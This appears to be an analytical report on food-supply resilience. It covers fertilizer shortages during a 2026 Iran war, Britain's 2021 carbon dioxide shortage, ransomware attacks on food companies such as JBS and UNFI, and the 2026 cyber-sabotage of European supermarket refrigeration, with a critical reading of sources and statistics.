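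Gas typically makes up 60–80% of the cost of production, according to IFA, so companies build plants where gas is cheap. USGS's *Nitrogen (Fixed)—Ammonia* (2026) lists new plants under development in Asia, Eastern Europe and North America. European plants are among the most expensive to run, and their owners may shut them when gas prices jump, so a working nitrogen plant can stand idle for months.

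The Gulf states make nitrogen fertilizer from cheap gas, and in 2024 they supplied 24.8% of the world's exports of it, by WTO figures in EconoTimes' *Kpler Analyst Puts September Middle East Fertilizer Export Drop at 70%-75%* (2026). India buys nearly two-thirds of its nitrogen imports from the region, according to FreshFruitPortal's *WTO highlights agricultural economies most vulnerable to global fertilizer trade shocks* (2026). Its own plants also rely on gas shipped from the Gulf, so closing the Strait of Hormuz threatens both its imported and its domestically made fertilizer, a risk that fertilizer companies' market shares don't show.

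The main bottlenecks for nitrogen fertilizer are the supply of natural gas and the routes by which gas and fertilizer travel. An intruder in a plant's control system might force a shutdown, and damage to high-pressure equipment could take months to repair. But ammonia plants operate on every inhabited continent, so the loss of one would mostly raise prices for nearby buyers.

### Phosphate and sulfur

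Manufacturers treat phosphate rock with sulfuric acid and then usually add ammonia to make diammonium or monoammonium phosphate (DAP or MAP). Most of the sulfur for the acid is a by-product of cleaning oil and gas, which is why 49% of the world's sulfur trade normally passes through the Strait of Hormuz. Morocco has about two-thirds of the world's known phosphate rock reserves, and it imports much of its sulfur through the strait.

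China mines far more phosphate rock than any other country but often restricts exports of the finished fertilizer to keep it affordable for Chinese farmers. A country's share of production can therefore overstate how much it supplies to the world market.

Phosphate rock can be stored indefinitely. American producers held 8.4 million tonnes at the end of 2025, nearly five months of the country's use, although the government had no stockpile. A stoppage at a mine would therefore take a while to affect fertilizer production. Sulfur and the plants that turn the rock into phosphoric acid are harder to do without, and sulfur ran short in 2026.

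### Potash

Of the three main fertilizer nutrients, potash is the most concentrated by company, at least in the United States. The country imports 92% of the potash it uses, and four-fifths of those imports come from Canada. Canada, Russia and Belarus together mine 63% of the world's supply.

The potash industry also has spare capacity. In 2025, world capacity was 66.1 million tonnes and output was about 49 million, or roughly three-quarters of capacity. Some of the spare capacity may be hard to use because of its location or trade restrictions. Soil that has received potash regularly can also often go a year with less. Production depends on a small group of mines and firms, and a cyberattack on one of them could raise prices for months without much effect on the food supply.

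### Why the harm arrives a year late

Shops notice within days when a slaughterhouse stops, but a loss of fertilizer takes much longer to affect them. A maize farmer who cannot get nitrogen in spring harvests a smaller crop in autumn, which leaves less food for people and animals over the following year. In an interview that Dawn carried in March 2026, Jean-Marie Paugam, a senior WTO official, said of the fertilizer shortage that "the effect compounds the following year".

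The delay is even longer for phosphate and potash. IFA explains that farmers cut these first when prices rise because the soil can supply them for a time, while a crop short of nitrogen suffers at once. The risk to yields then builds over several seasons.

The delay gives governments time to look for other suppliers and farmers time to adapt. Farmers can switch to soybeans, which need little nitrogen fertilizer because bacteria on their roots take nitrogen from the air. They can also apply less fertilizer per hectare. The last kilogram on a field adds less to the harvest than the first, so a 10% cut in nitrogen usually reduces the yield by less than 10%. But fertilizer that arrives after the weeks when a crop needs it does little for that crop.

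In May 2026 IFA estimated how much less fertilizer farmers would use in the 2026–27 season if the war lasted three months or a year.

| Nutrient | Three-month war | Twelve-month war |
|---|---|---|
| Nitrogen | −1.2% | −3.7% |
| Phosphate | −2.9% | −6.7% |
| Potash | −2.5% | −4.9% |

Potash does not pass through Hormuz, but IFA still expected farmers to buy less of it because they would have spent their money on nitrogen and phosphate.

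### What the war with Iran did to fertilizer

Shipping through the Strait of Hormuz almost stopped after the war began on 28 February 2026. According to IFA's tracking data, only four ships carrying sulfur and two carrying urea left the Gulf over the next two months. At the end of April, another 33 loaded ships were stuck inside with about 1.4 million tonnes of fertilizer and raw materials, more than half of it urea. China, Russia, Turkey and Egypt introduced or tightened limits on their fertilizer exports, which made the shortage worse for other countries.

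Urea prices rose fast and fell nearly as fast. *Four Months After the Strait of Hormuz Closure* (Wing, Chakravorty and colleagues, 2026) reports that urea at New Orleans reached about $710 a short ton in April and was below its pre-war price by mid-June. It attributes the fall to China resuming exports, some cargoes leaving through ports in Oman, buyers having already covered part of their immediate needs, and traders no longer betting on a very long closure. The World Bank's forecast of a 31% rise in fertilizer prices for 2026, as Clarksen (2026) recounts, fitted phosphate much better than urea.

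The United States and Iran agreed a ceasefire in June, but fighting soon resumed. DatamarNews' *WTO highlights vulnerability of Brazil and other fertilizer importers* describes renewed American airstrikes and Iranian threats to ships. Fertilizer traffic through the strait was close to zero for much of July and August. Rahman (2026), in *Middle East fertiliser exports decline by 70% as Iran war disrupts supplies*, reported that the drop had continued into autumn. The cargo-tracking company Kpler estimated that Middle Eastern fertilizer exports fell to 994,000 tonnes in September, from 3.41 million a year earlier.

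Estimates of the worldwide loss in fertilizer trade vary widely. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) found that trade in the first four months of 2026 fell 30%, from 58 million tonnes to 41 million, according to Dawn's *Global fertiliser trade down 30pc this year amid Mideast war* (2026). The shipping association BIMCO put the fall since the start of the war at 11%, according to MarineLink's *Fertilizer Shipments Should Bounce Back with U.S.-Iran Deal* (2026). Researchers at the International Food Policy Research Institute (IFPRI) calculated that nitrogen exports fell 9% in the first half of the year and phosphate exports fell slightly more.

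The lower figures are more believable as a measure of the war's effect. The Strait of Hormuz was open for half of FAO's four-month period, before the fighting started, so its blockage could hardly have removed 30% of world trade over those four months. Export restrictions elsewhere and late reporting by customs offices may each account for some of the difference.

Other producers made up part of the shortfall. China exported 47% more nitrogen in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier, and the United States nearly 60% more. Together they exported about 1.3 million extra tonnes, measured by nitrogen content. By 18 September the strait had been shut for longer than the six months in IFA's middle scenario, yet nitrogen prices were returning to pre-war levels, according to IFPRI's *How are fertilizer markets coping with the continued closure* (2026).

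Phosphate did not recover in the same way, because extra mines don't help without sulfur. By August, the price of sulfur had more than doubled and manufacturers in the Americas had cut production (S&P Global, *Sulfur scramble*, 2026). Russia banned sulfur exports until the end of the year. CoBank, an American farm lender, forecast that damaged plants, long outages and missing raw materials would reduce world phosphate capacity to 13% below its pre-crisis level (summarised in Fertilizer Daily, 2026). DAP still cost $915–935 a tonne in September (Clarksen, *DAP holds at $915–935/t as phosphate stays tight while potash softens*, 2026).

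The war's effect on the price of each fertilizer depended largely on how much gas or sulfur went into making it. The fertilizer research centre IFDC (2026) noted that ordinary potash held steady at around $350 a tonne from April. Potassium sulfate, which takes sulfur to make, rose by more than a third in some markets.

Food itself has so far been in good supply. FAO forecast a 2026 cereal harvest of 2.979 billion tonnes, 2.1% below the previous year's but still the second largest on record, according to EconoTimes' *Hormuz Fertilizer Disruptions Raise 2027 Food Supply Risks* (2026). FAO's food price index was 5.8% higher in September than a year before, though costlier fuel and freight will explain part of the rise.

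The full effect of the fertilizer shortage will show in the 2027 harvests. S&P Global has already cut its forecasts for Brazilian maize and soybeans by 6 million tonnes each. A strong El Niño, a warming of the Pacific that disturbs weather around the world, was also likely by the end of 2026, and would make it hard to tell crops lost to drought from crops lost to missing fertilizer. Hebebrand, Glauber and colleagues (2026), in *The Iran war's impacts on global fertilizer markets and food production*, warned in April that the war came when supply chains were still vulnerable to political shocks.

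A rise in fertilizer prices does not affect all farmers equally. India and Pakistan subsidise fertilizer, so their farmers pay little more when the world price rises. According to the Food Security Portal, a site run by IFPRI, these subsidies also keep demand high, which leaves less fertilizer for countries without them. IFA expects some of the largest cuts in fertilizer use to be in Africa, where many farmers already use little and have less room to economise.

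The war damaged industrial plants and blocked a route that normally carries a third of the world's traded urea and half its traded sulfur. More than six months later, nitrogen prices were near normal but phosphate was scarce. A cyberattack on one fertilizer company would remove much less supply than the war did. The company's customers could lose a season's supply if the attack came at a bad time and they had no other seller. A worldwide shortage would require outages that lasted into the application season, either at many producers or in the supply of gas or sulfur.

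### The British carbon dioxide shortage of 2021

Fertilizer plants can also affect the food supply within days, through the carbon dioxide they sell. Slaughterhouses use the gas to stun pigs and chickens before killing them. Packers seal it in trays to make fresh food last longer, and dry ice, its solid form, keeps frozen food cold during delivery.

On 15 September 2021 the American company CF Industries stopped both of its British fertilizer plants, at Ince and Billingham, because natural gas had become too expensive. The British Poultry Council, quoted by Just Food, said the plants supplied 60% of the carbon dioxide produced in the United Kingdom. BusinessLIVE's *Battered UK food supplies hit by fallout from Europe's energy crisis* (2021) reported that within days the online grocer Ocado had stopped delivering frozen products and the meat industry had warned that businesses could "grind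 to a halt" inside two weeks.

Just Food reported that a few poultry companies went back to older, slower electrical stunning equipment and saved their gas for slaughter instead of packaging. This shortened the meat's shelf life but allowed slaughter to continue. A plant that had scrapped its old equipment could not have switched back.

The gas supplier BOC (2021) had other ways to cover a shortage of carbon dioxide. When the Billingham plant broke down earlier that year, BOC brought in carbon dioxide from as far away as Spain and Romania. It also had storage tanks, European suppliers that did not all depend on ammonia, and a haulier on retainer to provide tankers at short notice.

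On 21 September, before it was clear whether these measures would be enough, the government agreed to cover part of Billingham's operating costs for three weeks so that production could restart immediately (UK government, 2021). A minister told Parliament by letter that the aim was to avoid harm to the food supply chain and critical infrastructure. The gas had to go to British customers, and ministers later suspended parts of competition law so that suppliers could coordinate.

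Food producers still had to pay for the carbon dioxide. The government told them to expect its price to rise by 400%, to five times what they had been paying, according to Reuters' *Britain tells its food industry to prepare for CO2 price shock* (2021). On 11 October, an industry deal replaced CF's subsidy with a pre-agreed price for the gas.

The episode threatened meat supplies more than it reduced them, and because the plant restarted quickly, it is impossible to know how bad a longer stoppage would have been. The shortage was of carbon dioxide, which came mainly from one firm's plants. A cyberattack could also interrupt that supply, but the effect would last only if the stoppage went on longer than stored gas, imports and other stunning methods could cover. An earlier breakdown at Billingham in 2021 caused a similar interruption, and imports covered it.

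Nobody could have predicted the shortage from market shares in meat, because those cover only companies that slaughter chickens and pigs, and CF produced fertilizer. CF's 60% share of carbon dioxide production was easy to find, but only for someone who already knew that a chicken plant depended on a fertilizer plant, which would stop when gas became expensive. The food industry had less excuse than most for missing this dependence, since a carbon dioxide shortage had almost crippled it in 2018, according to The Grocer. As the October deal neared its end, companies were worrying about their supply again.

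## What have cyberattacks on food companies disrupted?

Cyberattacks have stopped food companies for days or weeks at a time, whereas the war with Iran held up fertilizer for months. Most of the well-documented cases involved ransomware on ordinary business computers. A few left gaps on supermarket shelves, but none of the attacks described here caused a lasting shortage.

### The attack on JBS

On Sunday 30 May 2021, ransomware hit JBS, the world's largest meat producer. It affected servers supporting its North American and Australian IT systems, according to Insurance Journal (2021). JBS USA (2021), the American arm, said it then voluntarily shut down all its systems to isolate the intrusion.

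The shutdown halted JBS's cattle slaughter in the United States and Canada for a day, The Western Producer reported in *JBS paid $11M to end cyberattack*, and closed several Australian plants. By Thursday 3 June every site was running normally. JBS USA said it lost less than one day's production and expected to make it up by the end of the following week.

That figure covers the whole American business, including the chicken company Pilgrim's, so some beef plants may have lost more than a day. The timing also helped, because Monday was the Memorial Day holiday, when many American plants would have been closed or running short shifts anyway. The plants recovered faster than some meat buyers and analysts had expected, according to The Poultry Site's *JBS says it paid equivalent of $11 million in ransomware attack* (2021). JBS credited its encrypted backup servers, which the attackers had not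 reached.

JBS confirmed on 9 June that it had paid a ransom worth $11 million. The company said the vast majority of its plants were already working when it paid. It said it paid to prevent unforeseen problems and make sure the attackers took no data, although its preliminary investigation had found no sign that any customer, company or employee data was compromised. The ransom was equal to about three weeks of the company's IT spending, which was more than $200 million a year.

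### A fifth or a quarter of American beef

Press reports gave different figures for the share of American beef that the attack affected. *Cyberattack on food supply followed years of warnings* (McCrimmon and Matishak, 2021) gives "more than a fifth", while *Commodity Firms' M&A Binge Creates Big, Tempting Hacker Targets* (Bloomberg Law, 2021) gives "almost a quarter".

Both figures are probably rounded from the same number. Bloomberg Law also cites an investor report by Tyson, a rival, that gave JBS 23% of the country's maximum beef capacity, which is more than a fifth and almost a quarter. Any remaining difference may come from counting different things. A company's share of maximum capacity differs slightly from its share of the cattle slaughtered in a given week, and the share also changes if the count leaves out older cows and bulls.

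These figures don't measure how much beef was lost, which also depends on how long the plants were shut. Losing 23% of capacity for one day, as in the cyberattack, removes about a quarter of a day's national slaughter. The 2019 fire in Kansas removed only 6% of capacity, but for about four months, which adds up to roughly five days of national slaughter, or about twenty times the loss from the cyberattack.

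### Did meat prices jump?

Wholesale meat prices rose after the attack on JBS, according to Food & Beverage Insider's *JBS confirms ransom payment to criminals* (2021). An NPR report carried by GPB said beef markets were briefly rattled, and a spokesperson for the meat industry's trade association said the attack ultimately caused little disruption. The association represents JBS, so it had reason to play the attack down.

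The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reports much more serious disruption. Its blog post *Grocery Store Attacks Highlight a Growing Food Safety Concern* (2026) attributes a supply shortage and a 25% spike in meat prices to the attack. The report that the post summarises, *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2026), also describes a shortage in the United States and other countries.

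The 25% figure is hard to believe as an effect of the attack. The blog post gives no source for it and does not specify the meat, prices or dates. Early fear of a long stoppage can move a market further than the lost output would, but the Kansas fire removed far more beef, and the average price of fattened cattle moved by about 11% at its worst. Food prices were also already high in mid-2021, so a comparison over several months could include increases unrelated to the JBS attack.

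According to the same post, JBS, the fruit company Dole and the dairy brand Fairlife were shut down until someone paid a ransom. But JBS said most of its plants were running before it paid.

Concentration was directly responsible for one effect of the attack, a gap in federal reports of livestock and meat prices. The US Department of Agriculture withholds a price if too few companies contribute to it, since rivals could otherwise work out each other's business. Without data from JBS, some key prices had too few contributors to be published. Ranchers and meat buyers therefore had less information than usual just when they were trying to judge the damage.

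### Grain cooperatives and a Dutch cheese shortage

Later in 2021, ransomware struck American grain cooperatives, which are elevator and farm-supply businesses owned by the farmers who use them. In an April 2022 notice, the FBI counted six attacks between 15 September and 6 October 2021, during the harvest. Some cooperatives stopped production completely, while others lost only administrative functions. NEW Cooperative, in Iowa, took its systems offline to contain the intrusion, and the attackers demanded $5.9 million. Crystal Valley, in Minnesota, could not accept major payment cards for a time.

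Cooperatives publish less about their finances than listed companies do, so the total cost and the length of each outage are hard to establish. Farmers probably noticed the outages more than shoppers did, because grain was already in storage and other elevators kept working.

A Dutch case from April 2021 was shorter but more visible to the public. Bakker Logistiek stores and delivers food for supermarkets, much of it chilled. After a ransomware attack, it could not take orders or plan deliveries, and its staff could not tell where products were in its very large warehouses. Albert Heijn, the biggest Dutch supermarket chain, ran short of packaged cheese even though the cheese was in the warehouse throughout. Deliveries recovered after about a week, and no cost figure appears to be public.

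Gregory (2025) quotes a warning from the industry's threat-sharing body that an attack on one food company can also harm its suppliers and partners. Dairy farmers are vulnerable because they can't store milk for long. When attackers hit Schreiber Foods, an American dairy company, in 2021, milk deliveries resumed only after five days.

### United Natural Foods

The costliest of these cases was a June 2025 cyberattack on United Natural Foods (UNFI), a wholesaler that supplies Whole Foods and many smaller grocers. The attack led UNFI to shut down its entire online ordering platform, as Ashford recounts in *Hackers Are Targeting US Farms and Food Companies*. Cybersecurity Dive reported that critical online systems were down for several weeks. Electronic ordering and invoicing were working again before the end of June, according to SC Media's *UNFI expects financial hit from cyberattack as recovery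 continues*.

UNFI continued to distribute some food manually, but slowly. Warehouse staff worked overtime, and some food spoiled. Some shops that UNFI supplied, including branches of Whole Foods, had gaps on their shelves that June.

UNFI forecast that the cyberattack would reduce its sales by $350–400 million and cost it $65–75 million before tax, according to Distribution Strategy Group's *UNFI Restores Operations After Cyberattack, Cuts Profit Outlook for Fiscal 2025* (2025). The itemised expenses were $25 million, including $20 million for extra labour, spoilage and inefficient manual work. The other $40–50 million is probably the profit UNFI would have made on the lost sales, since it equals 11–13% of those sales, a plausible gross margin for a grocery wholesaler.

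UNFI lost $87 million in the quarter of the attack, which was more than the attack was forecast to cost, so other things must have contributed. The lost sales were a little over 1% of the $31.8 billion in sales that UNFI (2025) reported for the full year. The company expected its insurance to be adequate, and it made a profit of $35 million in the same quarter of 2026, according to The Shelby Report (2026).

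### Why plants stop when office computers fail

In most of these cases, the companies stopped their machinery because they had lost the information they needed to run it, or because they thought it safer to disconnect everything. Nobody has shown that an attacker tampered with the machinery in those cases.

A slaughterhouse depends on its records as much as a cold store does. Without them it can't pay farmers correctly or trace a batch it has to recall. Paper can replace some of them, but as UNFI found, that is expensive for a business handling thousands of products.

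Caution is an equally important reason to stop production. A company rarely knows at first how far an intruder has got. If it keeps operating and the ransomware spreads to the plant's control systems, repairs could take much longer. Stopping for a day to check can therefore be the better choice, even if those systems turn out to be untouched.

It is often impossible to tell from outside whether an attack affected a company's industrial control systems. JBS said the criminals never reached its "core systems", but it did not define the term, and its investigation was still under way when it made its last statement. Published accounts of the UNFI attack cover ordering, invoicing and warehouse work, but it is unclear from them whether any automated warehouse equipment was involved.

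The July 2026 attack on Fairlife, a milk brand owned by Coca-Cola, is a more likely case of intruders reaching OT. Coca-Cola told the US financial regulator that the intruders had got into part of Fairlife's systems, "including its production-related systems", according to TechRadar's *Coca-Cola shuts down Fairlife dairy production lines following ransomware attack* (2026). That phrase could equally mean the controllers on a bottling line or the software that schedules the line, which would usually count as IT.

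Production stopped at Fairlife's four American plants after a cyberattack. Coca-Cola, which owns Fairlife, had restarted most production by 27 July, eleven days after it disclosed the attack. In a statement quoted in *Coca-Cola resumes ‘majority’ of Fairlife U.S. production after cyberattack* (Wenk, 2026), the company said shops were "largely unimpacted" because there was stock to sell. Fairlife's milk keeps longer than ordinary fresh milk, so it is easier to stock. Coca-Cola expected no material effect on its results, though a large loss can still be immaterial for a company of its size.

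Company assurances about OT can also be wrong. John Hoffman, a food-security researcher at the University of Minnesota, told NPR about a plant where the manager and a senior executive assured him that a computer on the production floor was not connected to the internet. The supervisor using it then said he could log in from home to monitor and control equipment.

Whether an attack hits IT or OT affects how long a stoppage could last and what else could go wrong, though it may not matter to a shop waiting for a delivery. A company can restore an order system from backups, but not spoiled food. The attackers who tampered with supermarket refrigeration in 2026 directly caused spoilage and fires.

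The known cases are not a representative sample. Kulkarni and colleagues found thirty documented incidents across the whole food and agriculture sector from July 2011 to April 2023, while the industry itself recorded 167 ransomware attacks in 2023 alone. An attack that stops production at a famous brand is much more likely to make the news than one that encrypts a small bakery's payroll, so the documented cases probably overstate the share of attacks that stop production. They may also miss stoppages at private companies that had no duty to disclose them.

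### Counting ransomware attacks

The most widely quoted statistics come from the Food and Ag-ISAC, an Information Sharing and Analysis Center through which food and agriculture companies warn each other about threats. It compiles its counts from public sources, dark-web monitoring, its members and other such centres, according to The Record (2025). The counts cover other countries as well as the United States.

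Food and Ag-ISAC's figures for attacks in 2025 appear to conflict. *Food and ag sector weathers more ransomware attacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports 206 attacks in 2024 and 265 in 2025, but the centre's own August 2026 report, *State of the Threat* (Food and Ag-ISAC, 2026), gives 295 for 2025.

The most likely explanation is that the centre added 30 attacks it learned of later. Criminals may name a victim weeks or months after breaking in, and companies can be slow to disclose attacks. The count for the first quarter of 2025 also rose, from 84 attacks to 86. The total for 2024 fell from 212 in Food Ingredients First's *Cyber attacks on US food and agri businesses surge* (2025) to 206 in Johnson's article, perhaps because the centre removed duplicates or moved some victims to other sectors.

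The August report still gives the increase in 2025 as 29%, which matches a rise from 206 to 265. A rise from 206 to 295 would be 43%, so the centre seems to have updated the total but not the percentage.

The report counts 227 attacks in the first seven months of 2026, up 62% from 140 in the same months of 2025. One of its totals for all sectors must be a misprint, because the report describes 4,272 attacks in 2026 as a 22.7% increase on 4,381. The table uses 3,481 instead, which fits the percentage.

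| Period | Food and agriculture | All sectors | Food's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 206 | 3,508 | 5.9% |
| 2025, first count | 265 | 6,377 | 4.2% |
| January–July 2025, revised | 140 | 3,481 (corrected) | 4.0% |
| January–July 2026 | 227 | 4,272 | 5.3% |

On the first count, recorded attacks on food companies rose 29% in 2025, while attacks across all sectors rose 82%. In early 2026, attacks on food companies grew faster, rising 62% compared with about 23% for all sectors. Over the two years together, the difference mostly disappears. If attacks continued at the January–July rate for the rest of 2026, the year's total would be 89% above 2024 for food companies and 109% above it for all sectors.

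The number of attacks also varies unevenly from month to month. December 2025 had 80 of that year's 295 attacks, four times the average of the other months. January and February 2026 together had fewer attacks than the same months of 2025, so the whole increase came from March onwards.

### Are criminals choosing food companies?

After the JBS attack, Bloomberg Law argued that mergers had made a few food and energy companies tempting targets, because a company that loses millions each day it is shut is more likely to pay a ransom. This is a plausible explanation for the size of the ransom and for what criminals do once they realise which company they have attacked.

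It is less convincing as an explanation of who gets attacked. The Food and Ag-ISAC describes most ransomware as opportunistic, and its representative said in AgFunderNews' *More than half of all cyber attacks in agrifood are ransomware* (2024) that gangs often do not know who their victim is until they have broken in. Food's share of recorded attacks was also slightly lower in early 2026 than in 2024.

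One gang, CL0P, may be an exception. Food and agriculture made up 9.2% of its attacks in 2025, against an average of 4.2% for all gangs, and the centre took this to suggest a slight preference for the sector. But CL0P had also carried out a mass attack on users of one file-sharing product, which PNW Ag Network's *Ag ransomware attacks on the rise* gives as one reason for the high counts in early 2025. If food companies used that product more than other companies did, they would make up a larger share of CL0P's victims even if the gang had no preference for the sector. Many companies depended on the product, so a single campaign against it could add dozens of victims to the count.

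Food's rank among targets of cyberattacks depends heavily on which industries it is compared with. In 2026, the Food and Ag-ISAC placed food and agriculture eighth among the sectors it tracks. The industrial security company Dragos placed food and drink second, but only among manufacturers, according to FoodProcessing's *Manufacturing accounts for 69% of industrial ransomware incidents*. Food is one of the largest branches of manufacturing, so it would rank high in that comparison even if criminals chose factories at random.

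### How better tracking inflates the trend

A tracker only records the attacks it finds:

recorded attacks = actual attacks × share detected

Suppose criminals carry out 1,000 attacks every year. If a tracker finds 40% of them one year and 60% the next, its count rises by 50%, from 400 to 600, even though the number of attacks hasn't changed.

The Food and Ag-ISAC acknowledges this problem. It attributed the 82% rise across all sectors in 2025 partly to "an improved ability to track ransomware attacks" and partly to a real escalation, without estimating how much was due to each. Food Logistics' *2025 Saw 45% Increase in Ransomware Attacks* reports another tracker's figure for the same year. If that tracker's coverage stayed constant and both counted the same kind of attack, the real increase would be 45%, and the Food and Ag-ISAC's detection rate would have improved by about a quarter, for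 example from 40% of attacks to 50%. Neither assumption is safe, but the gap between the two figures shows how much a reported growth rate can depend on the tracker.

Late reporting has the opposite effect. The centre had a year longer to find attacks from early 2025 than from early 2026, so the 2026 figure will probably grow. Some of the 62% increase is probably real, though these data are not enough to determine how much. Better tracking alone would probably have raised the all-sector count by about as much, but that count rose by only 23%.

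The totals are a poor measure of disruption because they count a stolen customer list the same as the closure of every JBS beef plant. They also don't separate AI-assisted intrusions from the rest, so the rise since March 2026 doesn't show how much AI has helped attackers.

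## What did the 2026 attacks on food refrigeration show?

In October and November 2026, attackers broke into industrial control systems in Europe and raised the temperature in food refrigerators and freezers, which spoiled food and started fires. They interfered with the machinery directly, whereas in the ransomware cases companies mostly stopped their own machinery. The first wave hit hundreds of French shops in a single night, but there is no sign that it caused a general shortage.

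### The French attack in October

On the night of 11 to 12 October, the attackers raised refrigeration temperatures at about 700 French supermarkets and other large shops. CERT-FR, the French government's computer-incident team, published the main official account, *Activités cyber offensives menées par des acteurs iraniens liés au CGRI* (2026), on 9 November. It reports heavy losses of stock and at least 15 fires. The attack hit Casino, Leclerc, Coopérative U, Metro, Carrefour and Intermarché shops. It also hit smaller parts of the trade, including several butchers, a slaughterhouse and some cooperative food factories. French investigators link the attack to simultaneous interference at a few small hydroelectric plants, where the effects were moderate.

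Some shops threw away their entire stock of perishable food, according to Al-Monitor's *France says Iran behind 'unprecedented' cyberattacks on fridges* (2026). Satter and Stargardter's *French officials accuse Iran of being behind refrigerator hacks* (2026) describes staff carting boxes of spoiled meat and melted ice cream to giant bins. It also quotes a supermarket owner who thought the national cost could reach tens of millions of euros, which seems to be the only public estimate.

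This is one owner's guess about hundreds of other businesses. A total of €20 million would be about €29,000 per site, and €50 million about €71,000. Either is believable for a supermarket that lost most of its chilled and frozen food. It is unclear whether the owner also counted fire damage, repairs and lost sales.

There appears to be no public figure for how long the shops took to recover. A shop whose refrigerators still work can restock from its next few deliveries, while one that has had a fire may need much longer. CERT-FR mentions no injuries.

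The attack left local gaps in supply. The Brussels Times' *Iran deems French cyberattack accusations baseless* (2026) carries a photograph of empty fresh-food cabinets in a shop in western France on 12 October. But this was not a systemic disruption by the definition used here. The attackers spoiled food at the end of the supply chain, so farms, factories and warehouses could mostly go on supplying more. Many customers also had another shop within reach.

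### The second wave in November

Three weeks later, on the night of 1 November, refrigerators and freezers began warming in other European countries. A supermarket in Sjöbo, Sweden, said hackers had set its units to 50°C. ABC News' *European grocery chains' freezers, refrigerators targeted in apparent cyberattacks* (2026) gives the same temperature for the French attack.

Martin (2026), in *France blames Iran for fridge cyberattacks, says some caused fires*, counts at least 11 affected countries. *European Refrigeration Systems Cyber Sabotage* (2026), a study by the security company DomainTools Investigations, names 13. It lists Belgium, Luxembourg, Sweden, the Netherlands, Ireland, Estonia and Portugal on the first night, then Italy, Finland, Germany and Romania as more victims came forward. The other two are Britain and France.

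The second wave hit more countries than the first but far fewer sites. The table gives the numbers that companies and trade bodies have published.

| Victims | Number affected | Out of | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coop shops, Sweden | 7 | more than 800 | under 1% |
| Carrefour shops, Belgium | 15 | 700 | 2% |
| SuperValu shops, Ireland | 13 | – | – |
| Cold stores, butchers and similar sites, Netherlands | 17 | – | – |
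| Independent meat suppliers, Britain | 3 | more than 300 | under 1% |
| Blood service sites, France | 3 | – | – |

These add up to 58, about a twelfth of the French total in October. The true number is higher, because the Swedish chain ICA and the Belgian chain Delhaize confirmed incidents without giving a figure, and several countries are missing from the count. Carrefour said all its Belgian shops stayed open because the attack had affected only a few units in each, mainly freezers.

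Coop had planned to upgrade its systems because of what happened in France, but the attackers struck before the upgrade. Some owners evidently needed more than three weeks to act on the warning, even when they had understood it.

The 2026 attacks on British meat suppliers' refrigerators destroyed no food because the affected units happened to be empty. *British food supply chain businesses affected by cyberattack* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that two members of the suppliers' trade association found refrigerators defrosting unexpectedly, and a third found that the temperature in its units had risen as high as 100°C. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cybersecurity agency, knew of "a couple of instances" and alerted other organisations that might be at risk. *UK meat processing firms hit amid fridge and freezer cyber attacks* (Reynolds and Davis, 2026) reports that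 the agency called the national impact "minimal".

The potential loss was greater at the French blood service. Attackers tampered with cold storage at three of its sites, but a separate monitoring system raised the alarm in time to save the stock, according to DomainTools Investigations. Because warming a refrigerator ruins its contents only if nobody notices for long enough, a monitor that doesn't depend on the refrigerator's own controls can prevent the loss even when the intrusion succeeds.

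On 4 November the European Commission, Europol's cybercrime centre and the EU's cybersecurity bodies issued a joint statement calling for immediate protective measures.

### France's case against Iran

On 9 November, France blamed the October attack on Shahid Kaveh, a cyber unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Minutes earlier, Reuters had reported that investigators privately suspected Iran. Jean-Noël Barrot, the foreign minister, called it "the first large-scale cyberattack aimed at sabotage on our national territory". France summoned the Iranian ambassador and promised to seek European sanctions, but none appear to have followed by early December. The Paris prosecutor opened an investigation into the head of the unit, two deputies and others not yet identified, and asked for international arrest warrants.

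The evidence France published is circumstantial. The strongest part is that whoever attacked the refrigerators used computer systems that were also used in the same period to scout other industrial equipment. The scouting followed methods that French investigators had seen Shahid Kaveh use since at least April. This argument holds only if they identified the unit correctly in April, and CERT-FR states that earlier finding without giving the evidence for it.

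The remaining clues are weaker. The attackers used a tool that the unit regularly uses, but other people can use it too. Investigators found traces of Farsi in the attackers' systems, though an impostor could have planted them. CyberbanNews, an outlet that France describes as the unit's mouthpiece, publicised the attack on 13 October, but by then shops had been throwing out food in public for a day.

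Together, the clues make Shahid Kaveh the most likely culprit, and its record is consistent with the attacks. American agencies say the unit is the same group as CyberAv3ngers, which they blame for attacks on water systems. According to CERT-FR, Shahid Kaveh also claimed a sabotage campaign against Israeli and American interests in March and April 2026, whose targets included Israeli refrigeration equipment. The French government may well have better evidence than it published, because its intelligence services contributed to the report. But Satter and Stargardter could not establish how France reached its conclusion, and DomainTools Investigations notes that nobody has independently verified it.

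Iran's foreign ministry rejected the accusation the next day. Xinhua's *Iran rejects France's accusation of involvement in cyberattack* (2026) quotes the ministry as calling the claim "baseless and malicious" and saying that France wanted to distract the public from its own policies towards Iran. Iran routinely denies carrying out cyberattacks, so its denial is weak evidence about who was responsible.

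A possible American precedent came in August, when freezers and refrigerators malfunctioned at six or more commissaries, the grocery shops on US military bases. The Pentagon has been investigating the malfunctions as suspected cyberattacks. *How AI is enabling faster, more dangerous cyber warfare* (Sabin, 2026) cites a report by the news site Nextgov that investigators suspect Iran, but a reported suspicion is much weaker than the formal accusation France made.

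### Who carried out the second wave?

France's report did not cover the November attacks, and no government appears to have formally blamed anyone for them.

Before France accused Iran, some experts suspected Russia. Cynthia Kaiser, a former deputy head of the FBI's cyber division, told Sabin that Russia was "a reasonable first suspect" because the victims were concentrated in Europe. Two pro-Russian groups, NoName057(16) and Z-Pentest, claimed responsibility in a video on 4 November, according to Sweden Herald's *Pro-Russian hacker groups claim responsibility for attacks on refrigeration systems across Europe* (2026).

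The groups' claim is doubtful. In *Did Russian Hacktivists Claim Freezer Cyber Attacks?*, Shakirov (2026) found that they offered no evidence and took credit only after someone else had suggested they were responsible. DomainTools Investigations adds that every detail in the video was already public. Groups like these want attention, and claiming someone else's attack is an easy way to get it. They may still have been responsible, because Russian-aligned hackers had claimed attacks on European refrigeration before.

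Romania's national cybersecurity director disagreed, saying that the attacks were technically simple and that he did not suspect a state. Simplicity is weak evidence against state involvement, since a government has no reason to use a difficult method when an easy one will do. But it does mean that more people could have carried out the attacks. By November, people had had three weeks to read about the French attack, so imitation could explain the second wave as well as Iranian involvement could. The two waves had similar effects and involved some of the same equipment, as one would expect in either case.

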